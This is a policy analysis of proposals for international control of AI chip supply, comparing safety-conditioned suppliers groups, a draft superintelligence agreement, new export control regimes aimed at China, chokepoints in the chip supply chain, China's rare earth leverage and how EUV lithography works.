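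One weakness in verification is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, because inspecting a suspected site needs the consent of every Council member. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services and by giving them everything the technical body learns. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Separately, any member with credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes and are meant as a last resort.

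The authors acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement today, and they offer a staged version that starts with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China. Even so, their supply rules could help governments that want something milder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that slowing AI or steering it towards particular safety techniques requires largely the same monitoring infrastructure as halting it, at least where a government wants high assurance.

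Barnett, a co-author of the draft, also considers how governments could lose the option. He thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, because so few factories make them. This favours starting early. However, a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, and a suppliers group that announced its conditions years in advance could prompt the same stockpiling.

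### Designs that move the decision elsewhere

O'Keefe and Belfield both build on export controls that national governments administer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger option, in which members share a list of controlled countries and a sale to any of them in effect needs a licence from an international authority. No single supplier could then make an exception for a favoured customer. Members would also have to give up the national discretion that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have always kept. It would be hard to stop a member from later breaking the arrangement, since the factories would still be on its territory.

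*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes attaching the conditions to the chip itself. Manufacturers would build in tamper-resistant modules that outsiders could audit, so the limits would still apply wherever the chip went, even to a hostile buyer. The companies would gain access to more markets and could follow one standard instead of several. This "safety-conditioned export framework" would depend less on judging the buyer's laws and much more on the module's security. Scher and colleagues think today's chips probably could not withstand a determined state. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop good mechanisms for use against a capable state trying to avoid detection, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared.

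Some proposals compare chips to nuclear material without calling for a suppliers group. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the comparison and calls for export licences and end-use checks to keep chips from rogue actors, but its plan for chip security gives the producing states no collective role.

### The designs side by side

On the questions that any safety-conditioned regime has to settle, the proposals of O'Keefe, Belfield and Scher and colleagues differ as follows.

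| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | The US and democratic allies at first, then most states that accept the package; China's place undecided | The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea at a minimum; probably not China | The US and China as leaders, with all other states invited; Taiwan by special arrangement |
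| What members withhold | AI chips and inputs for making them; perhaps cloud computing and dangerous models | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and, with some exceptions, other advanced chips |
| From whom | Non-members and expelled members | States that the International AI Agency has not found compliant | Non-members; for equipment, also members that lack the Council's approval |
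| On what condition | A frontier safety law, benefit-sharing and help in keeping dangerous AI from outsiders | A frontier safety law that meets the agency's safeguards, and chip tracking | No training above 10²⁴ operations, monitored data centres and limits on research |
| Who checks | Other members and experts from a central organisation | The International AI Agency | A technical body, foreign inspectors, and American and Chinese intelligence |
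| What happens to a violator | Expulsion and loss of supply | Loss of supply until it complies | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military action |

Suppose a country with no law on frontier AI wants to buy the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for a national data centre. In the final phase of the Secure Chips Agreement, the suppliers would refuse the order until the country had passed a law, set up a regulator and satisfied the International AI Agency that both worked. The suppliers could then ship the chips, each with an entry in the registry and perhaps a built-in location check. A local company that met the safety requirements could use the data centre to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a little over six months.

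Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the same country could qualify without a full system of frontier regulation, because it would promise not to do any frontier training. It would sign, declare any existing large clusters within 120 days, and accept continuous monitoring at the new site. The technical body would need two weeks' notice of the shipment and would normally approve it. The country could use the chips to run existing models for its hospitals, schools and businesses. If it tried to train a new model with all 100,000 chips, it would reach the prohibited level in less than ten hours.

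If a later government abandoned the rules, the suppliers in Belfield's agreement would stop selling chips to the country. It could keep using the chips it had as they became outdated, unless those chips needed regular approval that the suppliers could withhold. Under the draft agreement, the country would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to send its chips abroad or disable them. If it kept them and other states had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, those states could bomb the data centre.

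## Proposals for a new export control regime for chips

Other proposals for organising the chip suppliers are meant to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, which their proponents think the existing export control groups can't do. The proposals have little to do with AI safety. China could not qualify for supply by regulating its AI companies or admitting inspectors, so the result would be a denial regime like CoCom.

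### The case against Wassenaar

Russia is one of the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which seems the obvious forum for chip controls, and it can veto any change to the group's lists. According to *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 Just Security article on chipmaking equipment, Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, which has kept emerging technologies off the lists.

*Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2023) reports that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement failed to agree on significant proposals from allied states in December 2022, and blames Russia's membership. But the news story it cites was about export control changes that Wassenaar had published after the same meeting, so Russia can't have blocked everything that year. This probably doesn't matter much for chips, because a group that can pass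 only the changes Russia will tolerate is poorly suited to controls that Russia has no reason to support.

Casey notes that a state can join the Wassenaar Arrangement only if every member consents. CSIS points out that Singapore and Israel, like Taiwan, have significant chip industries but are not members. As a member, Russia could veto their admission.

National discretion is another problem. Wassenaar members may control more than the list requires, as the United States has done extensively, but its partners have no duty to follow. In 2023 the United States reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands to ban sales to China of the most advanced immersion DUV machines and to require licences for older models. Just Security reports that the Dutch licensing rules did not cover the older machines until September 2024, and that Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. Those companies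 now use multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several passes, to make more advanced chips than the machines could otherwise produce. This is good evidence that timing matters but weaker evidence against Wassenaar, because the delay arose in a deal among three friendly governments and could also happen under a new regime.

Wolf and Weinstein's most basic objection is to Wassenaar's purpose. The arrangement covers only weapons and the goods needed to make them, and it is not supposed to impede genuine civilian trade. Controls meant to hold back China's whole advanced chip industry wouldn't fit that mandate even if Russia left.

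### A fifth regime with wider purposes

In 2022, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime to stand beside the existing four: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Wolf had been the Commerce Department official in charge of US dual-use export controls from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They saw an opportunity in the export controls that the United States and more than 30 other countries had imposed on Russia, outside the four regimes, after it invaded Ukraine. They worried that this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and budgets.

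The new regime would take over the weapons-related controls that Russia can block in the older regimes. It would also serve purposes that those regimes mostly don't allow, such as stopping governments from using commercial technology to abuse human rights. Another purpose would be to respond to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on technology from civilian companies.

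In *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, testimony to the US Senate from February 2023, Wolf explains why the old mandate no longer seems sufficient. The mandate assumes that officials can usually tell a civilian application from a military one, which they cannot do for AI chips. When governments built the present system in the 1990s, the technology behind advanced weapons was also more likely to come from defence contractors than from commercial firms, such as those that now make AI chips.

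The broadest of the new purposes is strategic advantage. Wolf quotes a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, who said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that in fields such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls that followed in October covered advanced processors, the equipment for making them and the parts for making that equipment. This aim has no obvious limit, because a lead can always be larger, and that makes it harder for allies to know what they would be agreeing to.

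Wolf doubts that the United States can pursue such an aim alone for long. Foreign competitors could win the sales that American companies lose and use the income to overtake them. CSIS saw early signs of this in 2022. Applied Materials cut its quarterly sales forecast by about $400 million because of the October rules, and the head of ASML said Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Companies outside the United States might also redesign their products without American parts to escape the controls.

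Many allies couldn't have matched the American rules, because their laws generally let them control little beyond what the existing regimes list. Wolf says that most had to use their sanctions laws to impose export controls on Russia. He also expected the 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands to leave large gaps. Dutch and Japanese citizens, unlike Americans, could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and neither government would adopt an equivalent of the American list of restricted end users.

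Wolf and Weinstein therefore want allied governments to adopt ten common standards before attempting a full regime. Each government would gain the legal power to control unlisted goods quickly and to direct controls at particular countries, end users and uses. Its export control agency would have enough staff, coordinate licensing with its counterparts where possible, and share information about enforcement. The governments would also promise not to use the controls for purely protectionist ends. This is the most practical part of the plan, since a government can begin without waiting for a new organisation.

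### Narrower proposals for the chip industry

In 2022, CSIS proposed a coalition to deal specifically with China's high-end chip sector. It would be broader than Wassenaar and include chip-producing economies such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. Members would agree on the items to control, notify one another of exports in advance, and cooperate on customs and end-user checks. CSIS also wanted the US government to clarify its own policy. In 2018 the government had named 14 areas of technology for possible control, but four years later it still hadn't settled the exact requirements for some of them, which made it hard for allies to adopt its list.

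Larger coalitions find it harder to agree on a list of items to control, and removing Russia would not solve that problem. CSIS cites its own trade specialist, William Reinsch, who has testified that countries struggle to agree on what is important to control beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology.

Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0", a much smaller group than Wassenaar, made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with chipmaking equipment, which Just Security considers the most decisive point for constraining Chinese production, and later extend to the rest of the supply chain. All of these except Taiwan already belong to Wassenaar, so most of the new group's advantage would come from leaving out the other 37 members.

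Its purpose goes well beyond AI. Just Security expects China to overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of foundational chips, the simpler kind found in cars and refrigerators, and warns that Beijing could use other countries' dependence on these chips to coerce them. That is a real security concern, but it is also close to ordinary industrial rivalry, which Wolf and Weinstein's standards are meant to keep out of export controls. An ally could accept limits on chips for military AI but see no reason to stop selling the machines that make foundational chips.

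Membership would be voluntary, and trade benefits would encourage states to join. The model is the US–Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which offers Taiwan better access to the American market in exchange for aligning its export controls. Taiwan's own regulations must include the US foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Just Security proposes backing such offers with pressure, and cites the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American aid to any country that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. The MATCH Act, a pending bill, would apply similar pressure by extending US jurisdiction over equipment from allies that don't align their controls.

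### The STRIDE Act

According to Just Security, the beginnings of CoCom 2.0 are in H.R. 6058, the STRIDE Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025) would require the secretary of state to coordinate with countries that have significant capabilities in chip technology. It does not name these countries and would not create a new organisation.

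The secretary would seek common controls on almost every kind of chipmaking equipment, from lithography systems to cleaning tools, and on its critical parts. The bill also covers chip design software, servicing, technical assistance, and materials such as specialty gases and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings on wafers). The controls on parts and services matter because China already has many foreign machines, and their owners could still have them maintained if only new sales were banned. Partner governments would share information about end users, monitor exports together, and try to stop companies in one country from making sales that another country had blocked.

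The original text of STRIDE offers allies few rewards and includes penalties, although Just Security describes it as the carrot and MATCH as the stick. The secretary of state would regularly assess each partner's measures. If they were not enough to "fully prevent" transfers to countries of concern, an American review board would have 21 days to find and carry out a plan of action. The secretary would send the board recommendations for applying the foreign direct product rule to that country's chip technology, and could suggest companies and research institutions there for the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign organisations. Since "fully prevent" is a demanding standard and Washington alone would judge whether it was met, the arrangement looks more like an American review of other countries' controls than a club.

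The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the STRIDE Act by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026. FastDemocracy's *STRIDE Act* page shows no later action and no vote by the full House or the Senate. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export control measures to the annual defence bill. The article's listed topics include the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, but not STRIDE. Congress may therefore pass a law that pressures allies before one that requires the government to coordinate with them.

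### Members, lists and decisions compared

| | Fifth regime | CSIS coalition | CoCom 2.0 | STRIDE Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A core group of allies, not named | A group broader than Wassenaar, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | The US, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | Countries with significant chip capabilities, not named |
| What they control | Goods, software and technology that matter for weapons, strategic advantage or human rights | Technology for China's high-end chip sector | Chipmaking equipment first, then the rest of the supply chain | Equipment and its parts, materials, design tools, servicing and technical help |
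| How they decide | National licensing, coordinated where possible | A common list, with advance notice of exports | Voluntary membership, with harmonised rules and licensing | Coordination by the US secretary of state, who also assesses partners |

Wolf and Weinstein, CSIS and Just Security all blame the need for consensus for much of Wassenaar's trouble, but none proposes a voting rule to replace it. The name "CoCom 2.0" doesn't imply one either, since the original CoCom required unanimity. Six governments would reach agreement more easily than 42, but under unanimity the Netherlands would have the same veto that Russia has now. Under majority voting, the other five could order the Dutch government to stop ASML's sales, which it would be unlikely to accept. The members would probably keep the final say over their own exports, as they do in Wassenaar, and rely on trust and American pressure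 to coordinate them.

### Allies with different aims

The main objection to all these plans is that the allies don't share Washington's aim, or don't share it enough to accept the economic harm. Wolf lists several versions that he and Weinstein have heard from officials and commentators. One is that joining would bring a country more controls and economic harm, while staying out would let its companies take the customers that American companies lose to U.S. restrictions. Another is that agreement on broad principles tends not to last, so separate deals for each technology and country may work better. Officials in allied countries also dislike naming particular states as targets, and officials in countries that depend more on China economically fear retaliation.

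The Dutch cabinet has raised two of these concerns. It opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty, and Just Security reports that the Netherlands also fears that alignment could harm its relations with China. In April 2026 the Chinese government gave itself the power to forbid companies operating in China from complying with foreign claims of jurisdiction that it considers unjustified. ASML could then have to break either American or Chinese law.

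Wolf and Weinstein accept that the fear of retaliation is legitimate but argue that a coalition can reduce the harm, citing the support Lithuania received after its dispute with China over Taiwan. The comparison is not very reassuring for the Netherlands, since ASML has far more business at stake in China than Lithuanian exporters did. Wolf and Weinstein answer the complaint that nobody has a clear vision for the regime by saying that the allies should write one together. They add that a small group of allies makes almost all the core technologies of concern, which shows that the group could act but not that its members want to.

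Just Security argues that if allies adopted the same controls as the United States, the foreign direct product rule would become unnecessary and China would lose its grounds for acting against companies that obey it. Allies would thus be asserting their sovereignty. This is formally true, but a Dutch minister may see little difference between having American rules imposed and adopting identical ones to avoid that. Just Security's economic argument is more promising. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese firms for ASML's DUV machines, and equipment makers in different countries would face the same restrictions. But the first benefit would go to ASML's customers, while ASML would lose buyers. Better trade terms with the United States might make up for some of that loss, but not necessarily for ASML.

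The allies have already taken some steps, so the disagreement is about how far to go. Wolf thought the 2023 deal was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had restricted exports of specific goods to a particular country, outside the existing regimes, without an invasion prompting them. Allies are much more likely to agree to a short list of equipment with a clear military rationale than to a general effort to maximise America's lead.

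### Common ground and conflict with the safety-conditioned designs

CoCom 2.0 adds Germany to the five suppliers that Belfield considers essential to the Secure Chips Agreement. Both regimes would work outside Wassenaar, and both need common lists, checks on end users and ways to stop one supplier from filling orders that another has refused. Wolf and Weinstein's standards would help either regime, because a government needs legal power to refuse exports of unlisted chips, even on safety grounds.

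The conflict is over what members should do if China complies. Under Belfield's agreement, China could buy advanced chips if it met the conditions, and the sale would count as a success, but a government that wants the largest possible lead would consider it a failure. The two aims could also conflict legally. If the Netherlands licensed a chipmaking machine for a Chinese buyer that had met every safety condition, the US secretary of state could find under the STRIDE Act, as introduced, that the Dutch were not doing enough to prevent transfers, and recommend American controls on Dutch chip technology.

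## What counts as a chokepoint and which states hold one

Every proposal described so far depends on the second premise, that a few states control production steps that outsiders cannot soon replace. A step is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that they can stop a buyer who cannot find a substitute in time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a simpler definition, under which an input is a chokepoint if China needs it to produce advanced chips and can, for now, get it only from the United States and its allies. By that standard, advanced manufacturing equipment, photoresists, design software and licensed chip designs qualify.

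Refusing to supply these inputs would have very different effects, though. A factory that can't buy photoresist soon has to stop, while one that can't buy another lithography machine keeps running the machines it has.

### Four tests

Four questions bring out the differences:

1. How many suppliers are there, and in how many states?
2. How long would an outsider need to replace them?
3. Do past purchases keep working after sales stop?
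4. How soon does the buyer feel the refusal?

States matter more than companies on the first test, because a government can usually direct only the companies within its reach. Samsung and SK hynix compete fiercely in memory chips, but the South Korean government could stop both from exporting with a single decision.

Replacement time is the hardest of the four to estimate. Sastry and colleagues point out that EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Belfield argues that barriers to entry must be high because several near-monopolies in the chip supply chain still earn high margins, although other companies have tried to compete. This is good evidence about commercial rivals but weaker evidence about China, because a government that is willing to lose money can enter a market that private investors would avoid. CSET describes China's chip subsidies as an effort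 to build capacity against market forces.

Chips keep working after sales stop, but Belfield considers them hard to stockpile because new generations quickly surpass them. Leading developers' holdings also grow so fast that a fixed stock is soon small by comparison.

EUV machines do extremely well on the first two tests and poorly on the other two. Only one company supplies them and they have no quick substitute, but an installed machine can print chips for many years if someone maintains it.

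A large market share is not enough to make a chokepoint. Suppose one company makes 90 percent of the world's supply of some part and refuses to sell to a country that uses 5 percent. The company with the other 10 percent can supply that country, and any customers it drops to do so can buy from the larger company, so nobody goes without. Switching suppliers is easiest for interchangeable goods and harder for AI processors, since software written for one often needs changes to run on another.

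In 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for manufacturing other companies' chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. Despite TSMC's share, Taiwan would have needed South Korea's help to deny advanced chips to any buyer small enough for Samsung to supply.

### Blocking sets

A company needs every production step to make an AI chip, so supplier states can stop it by denying it just one. Every supplier of that step has to refuse, because the company needs only one willing seller. The blocking set for a step is the smallest set of states that together contains every supplier of it. A group of supplier states can deny a company the chip if it includes the whole blocking set for one indispensable step, but it cannot be sure of doing so if it has only most of the suppliers at each step.

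The table applies this to nine steps. It lists suppliers instead of market shares because even a supplier with a small share can be enough to defeat a refusal to supply. Each company appears under the state where it is headquartered, and the suppliers listed are those for chips at or near the frontier.

| Step | Main suppliers | Blocking set | What a refused buyer still has | When it feels the refusal |
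|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google (US) | US | Chips already bought | At once |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany), whose design software business is based in the US | US, perhaps with Germany | Installed software, until its licences expire | Usually at the next new design |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany); SK Siltron (South Korea) | Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Wafers in stock | Within months |
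| Photoresist for EUV | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan); smaller suppliers in South Korea and the US | Japan, South Korea and the US | A stock that deteriorates | Within months |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands | Installed machines | After years |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | US, Japan and the Netherlands | Installed machines | After years |
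| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | Taiwan, South Korea and the US | Chips already made | Within months |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | South Korea and the US | Memory in stock | Within months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL (Taiwan); Amkor, Intel (US); Samsung (South Korea) | Taiwan, the US and South Korea | Chips already packaged | Within months |

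Two of the sets contain a single state, and a third does too if Siemens' design software counts as American. A group could therefore be very small, but its members would first have to choose which step to control. Belfield's five suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) cover every row except wafers and possibly design software. Wafers are one of the weakest places to build a control, because Germany's Siltronic could keep selling them and Chinese companies make them too, though Belfield names them among the key chokepoints.

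The set of states that can supply an input sometimes grows, and using a chokepoint can weaken it by pushing buyers to find other suppliers. Japan once had a stronger position in photoresist, but after it tightened exports to South Korea in 2019, Korean chipmakers had good reason to develop suppliers at home.

The blocking sets also depend on how good a chip the buyer needs. Chinese companies design, manufacture and package AI chips and make many of the tools, though mostly at a lower standard than the companies in the table. If a buyer will accept these chips, the blocking set at most steps would have to include China, so no set could block China itself at those steps. A third country could in principle turn to Huawei for chips that the suppliers group refused to sell, but Huawei has few to spare because its output is still a small fraction of NVIDIA's.

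A country can have a large chip industry without belonging to any of these sets. Singapore and Israel, which CSIS wanted in its coalition, are examples. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European policy, calls them leaders in AI but finds that neither holds a significant chokepoint. A group might still want them as members, for instance to stop controlled goods passing through their ports, but it could cut off a buyer's supply without their help.

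### Refusing machines and refusing chips

The Netherlands alone can stop sales of EUV machines, but most countries don't buy them. If the Dutch government blocked sales to a state that has no chip factories, that state could still order chips from NVIDIA. The Netherlands could try to stop those orders by threatening to withhold machines from TSMC, but this would use its leverage against a partner and put the world's chip supply at risk.

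Refusing to sell chipmaking machines matters to countries that could otherwise make their own advanced chips, above all China. The full effect takes years, because a new factory needs a long time to build and to reach good output. For the same reason, a government that accepted the group's conditions in order to buy machines would wait years for the chips they make.

Withholding finished chips takes effect with the next shipment, and suppliers can resume sales just as fast. This makes chips much better suited to a safety-conditioned regime, which has to reward compliance as well as punish violations. But withholding chips requires more states. The United States could withhold today's leading chips on its own, because American companies design them. If the buyer hired another company to design a replacement, though, Taiwan and South Korea would also have to refuse to manufacture it, or South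 Korea would at least have to withhold the memory.

CSET recommends that the United States and its allies normally deny China advanced machines, photoresists and the software for running advanced chip factories, but broadly permit chip sales for peaceful commercial use. They would monitor those sales and restrict chips for uses such as military AI and surveillance. The machine controls would keep China dependent on imported chips, so the United States and its allies would keep the leverage of being able to withhold them.

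American policy since October 2022 has restricted both, which does more to limit China's computing power in the short run. It also leaves the United States less to withhold later and gives Chinese companies a protected market for their own chips. Under CSET's plan, Chinese designers would face foreign competition, but Beijing would still have a strong reason to develop its own machines. The plan would also let China buy the chips a frontier developer needs, with only end-use checks to prevent misuse. That is probably acceptable if the aim is long-term leverage, but hard to defend if the danger is a particular model in the next two years.

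### The comparison with nuclear suppliers

Belfield gives a figure of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear dual-use good, compared with one to three at many steps in the chip supply chain, which suggests that a chip group would be easier to run than the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The figures deserve some caution because neither Belfield nor Sastry et al. explain how the manufacturers were counted. Both credit the nuclear range to *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (Doyle, 2019), an edited book. The range may come from King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016), which gives approximate numbers of producers for a selection of goods, but only in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Belfield describes the range as worldwide, but if it comes from this report, it covers only the outside competitors of the group's members,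 and the worldwide totals would be higher.

The claim about chips in this comparison also differs slightly between papers. Sastry and colleagues write that "some" steps have only one company, but Belfield cites them for the claim that "many" do. In the table above, only EUV machines have one supplier, and most steps have three or more.

The broad conclusion still holds after these corrections, because even a dozen wafer and tool makers would be few by nuclear standards. But the comparison doesn't show that a chip group would be equally effective. The nuclear group's dual-use list covers goods that a weapons programme could seek from many sources, and its members accept lost sales because hardly any government wants another country to get the bomb. Chips have fewer suppliers, but refusing to sell them would mean much larger lost sales, and governments agree less about the danger.

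### China's leverage in minerals

The chip-supplying states also buy materials from abroad, and China dominates the supply of several that they need. China accounts for roughly 60 percent of the world's rare earth mining, more than 90 percent of refining and close to 90 percent of finished permanent magnets, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence on Chinese rare earths. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are not especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting. A few of the heavier ones are essential for electric cars, guided weapons and some data-centre hardware because they let magnets withstand heat.

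Refining is a strong chokepoint on the four tests. China does almost all of it, and according to the briefing, most alternative projects are unlikely to reach scale before about 2035. Installed magnets would keep working if supply were cut, but manufacturers would face a shortage once they used up their stock of materials, probably within months. China does not quite have a monopoly, so it is not a blocking set alone in the strict sense, but the remaining producers are too small to replace it soon.

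China has used this position repeatedly. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) lists export controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026. In 2024 China barred most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began to control exports of certain rare earths, and on 9 October it announced much wider rules. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) reported that these rules covered products with even trace Chinese content. They resembled American controls on foreign-made goods in this respect.

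According to the briefing, China also used its licensing system to map its adversaries' defence industries, because companies that apply for materials have to say who will use them. A chip suppliers group would learn a great deal about its buyers in the same way.

The clearest effect on American controls was the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which Washington issued at the end of September 2025. Companies on the US Entity List could try to avoid its restrictions by buying through subsidiaries, so the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It lasted less than six weeks. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says that Washington suspended the rule for a year in return for China delaying the October mineral controls.

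China also agreed to issue general licences covering rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for the benefit of American users and their suppliers, according to the White House fact sheet quoted by the accounting firm EY (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain.

Both governments have since extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported China's longer pause on the October controls. China's suspension of its 2024 ban on gallium and related materials runs to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use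 items export* (2026). But Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans dual-use exports to American military users.

A smaller version of this exchange took place earlier in 2025. In May the United States told the main design software companies to stop selling to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July after the two governments reached an understanding that covered rare earths. Design software passes the first test about as well as anything in the table, yet the restriction lasted only weeks because China could retaliate elsewhere.

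China has won limited concessions this way. The United States paused a rule that would have made its export controls harder to evade, but it did not remove the controls on advanced chips and machines. According to CEPA, it has also decided to let NVIDIA sell its H200 processor to China for a 25 percent fee, but the link to minerals is less clear in that case because the fee gives Washington a motive of its own. The truce is not secure either, since *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reports that China added ten American companies to its export control list in June 2026.

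China's leverage over minerals affects the choice of blocking set, because a smaller set leaves fewer states to share the retaliation. The Netherlands can stop EUV sales alone, but it would then be the obvious target, and the briefing reports that China cut mineral exports to the European Union as well as to the United States in 2025. Teer argues for joint economic deterrence and for allied measures that guarantee demand for minerals from outside China. A suppliers group could organise both, which is a reason to admit more states than the smallest blocking set requires. The group would have to hold together for a long time, because most of the new mines and refineries are a decade away.

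## EUV lithography as a lever

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sells them to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States but has never sold one in China. The Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the first planned sale there in 2019. Chinese chipmakers have kept advancing without the machines, so their value to a suppliers group depends on how hard the machines are to copy and how well a chipmaker can manage without them.

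### How an EUV machine works

ASML makes its 13.5-nanometre light from hot tin. The sequence below combines ASML's description with an explainer by van Gerven (2017), a Dutch technology journalist.

1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin into a chamber at 70 metres a second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A much stronger pulse then turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second.
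3. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it into the main part of the machine.
4. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask. The mask is a mirror too, with the chip's pattern on it in a material that absorbs light.
5. A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern, usually to a quarter of its size, and projects it onto the wafer.
6. The light changes the photoresist, or resist, so that a chemical can wash away some areas and leave the pattern behind for etching.

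Older machines focus light with lenses, but most materials, including glass and air, absorb EUV light, so EUV machines need mirrors and a near-vacuum. A single surface reflects little EUV light, so each mirror has more than 100 thin, alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that their weak reflections reinforce one another. The mirrors must also be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*.

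The resist is difficult because an EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. With fewer photons, the randomness in their arrival makes the edges of a line rougher. Shintake (2024) notes in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* that volume production of processors requires fewer than about three failures per 100 billion contacts, the tiny vertical connections in a chip.

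### Why the wavelength matters

The size of the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process. Engineers can lower it with better masks, resists and illumination, but not below 0.25. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, a presentation by ASML engineer Fomenkov (2019), gives 0.3 to 0.4 as typical.

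| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.32 | Physical limit (k1 = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 46 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV, the newest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 6 nm |

The EUV results at 0.32 match the 13 and 8 nanometres that ASML's *EUV lithography systems* advertises. In immersion machines, the water between lens and wafer raises the aperture above 1, so they collect more light, but not enough to make up for a wavelength 14 times longer.

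"Feature" here means the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. The distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is twice that. The smallest pitch an immersion machine can physically print in a single exposure is about 71 nanometres.

### How little light reaches the wafer

Van Gerven puts the theoretical maximum reflectivity of an EUV mirror at 74 percent and the record, as of 2017, at 70.3 percent. Shintake counts ten mirrors between the light source and the wafer in a standard machine. If each reflects 70 percent of the light, 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, remains after all ten. Losses at the mask reduce this to about 2 percent. Shintake assumes a more cautious 65 percent per mirror, which leaves 1.3 percent before the mask.

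Small flaws therefore multiply. A rival whose mirrors each reflected 60 percent of the light would get only 0.6 percent through ten of them, and would need a source almost five times as powerful to expose wafers at the same speed. But a powerful source is one of the hardest parts to build. ASML's current sources produce about 600 watts of EUV light, using lasers of up to 40 kilowatts, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*. By the arithmetic above, only about 12 of those watts would reach the wafer. ASML has also run a 1,000-watt source in San Diego and plans to have it ready for mass production by 2030, so a competitor would have to catch up with a source that is still improving.

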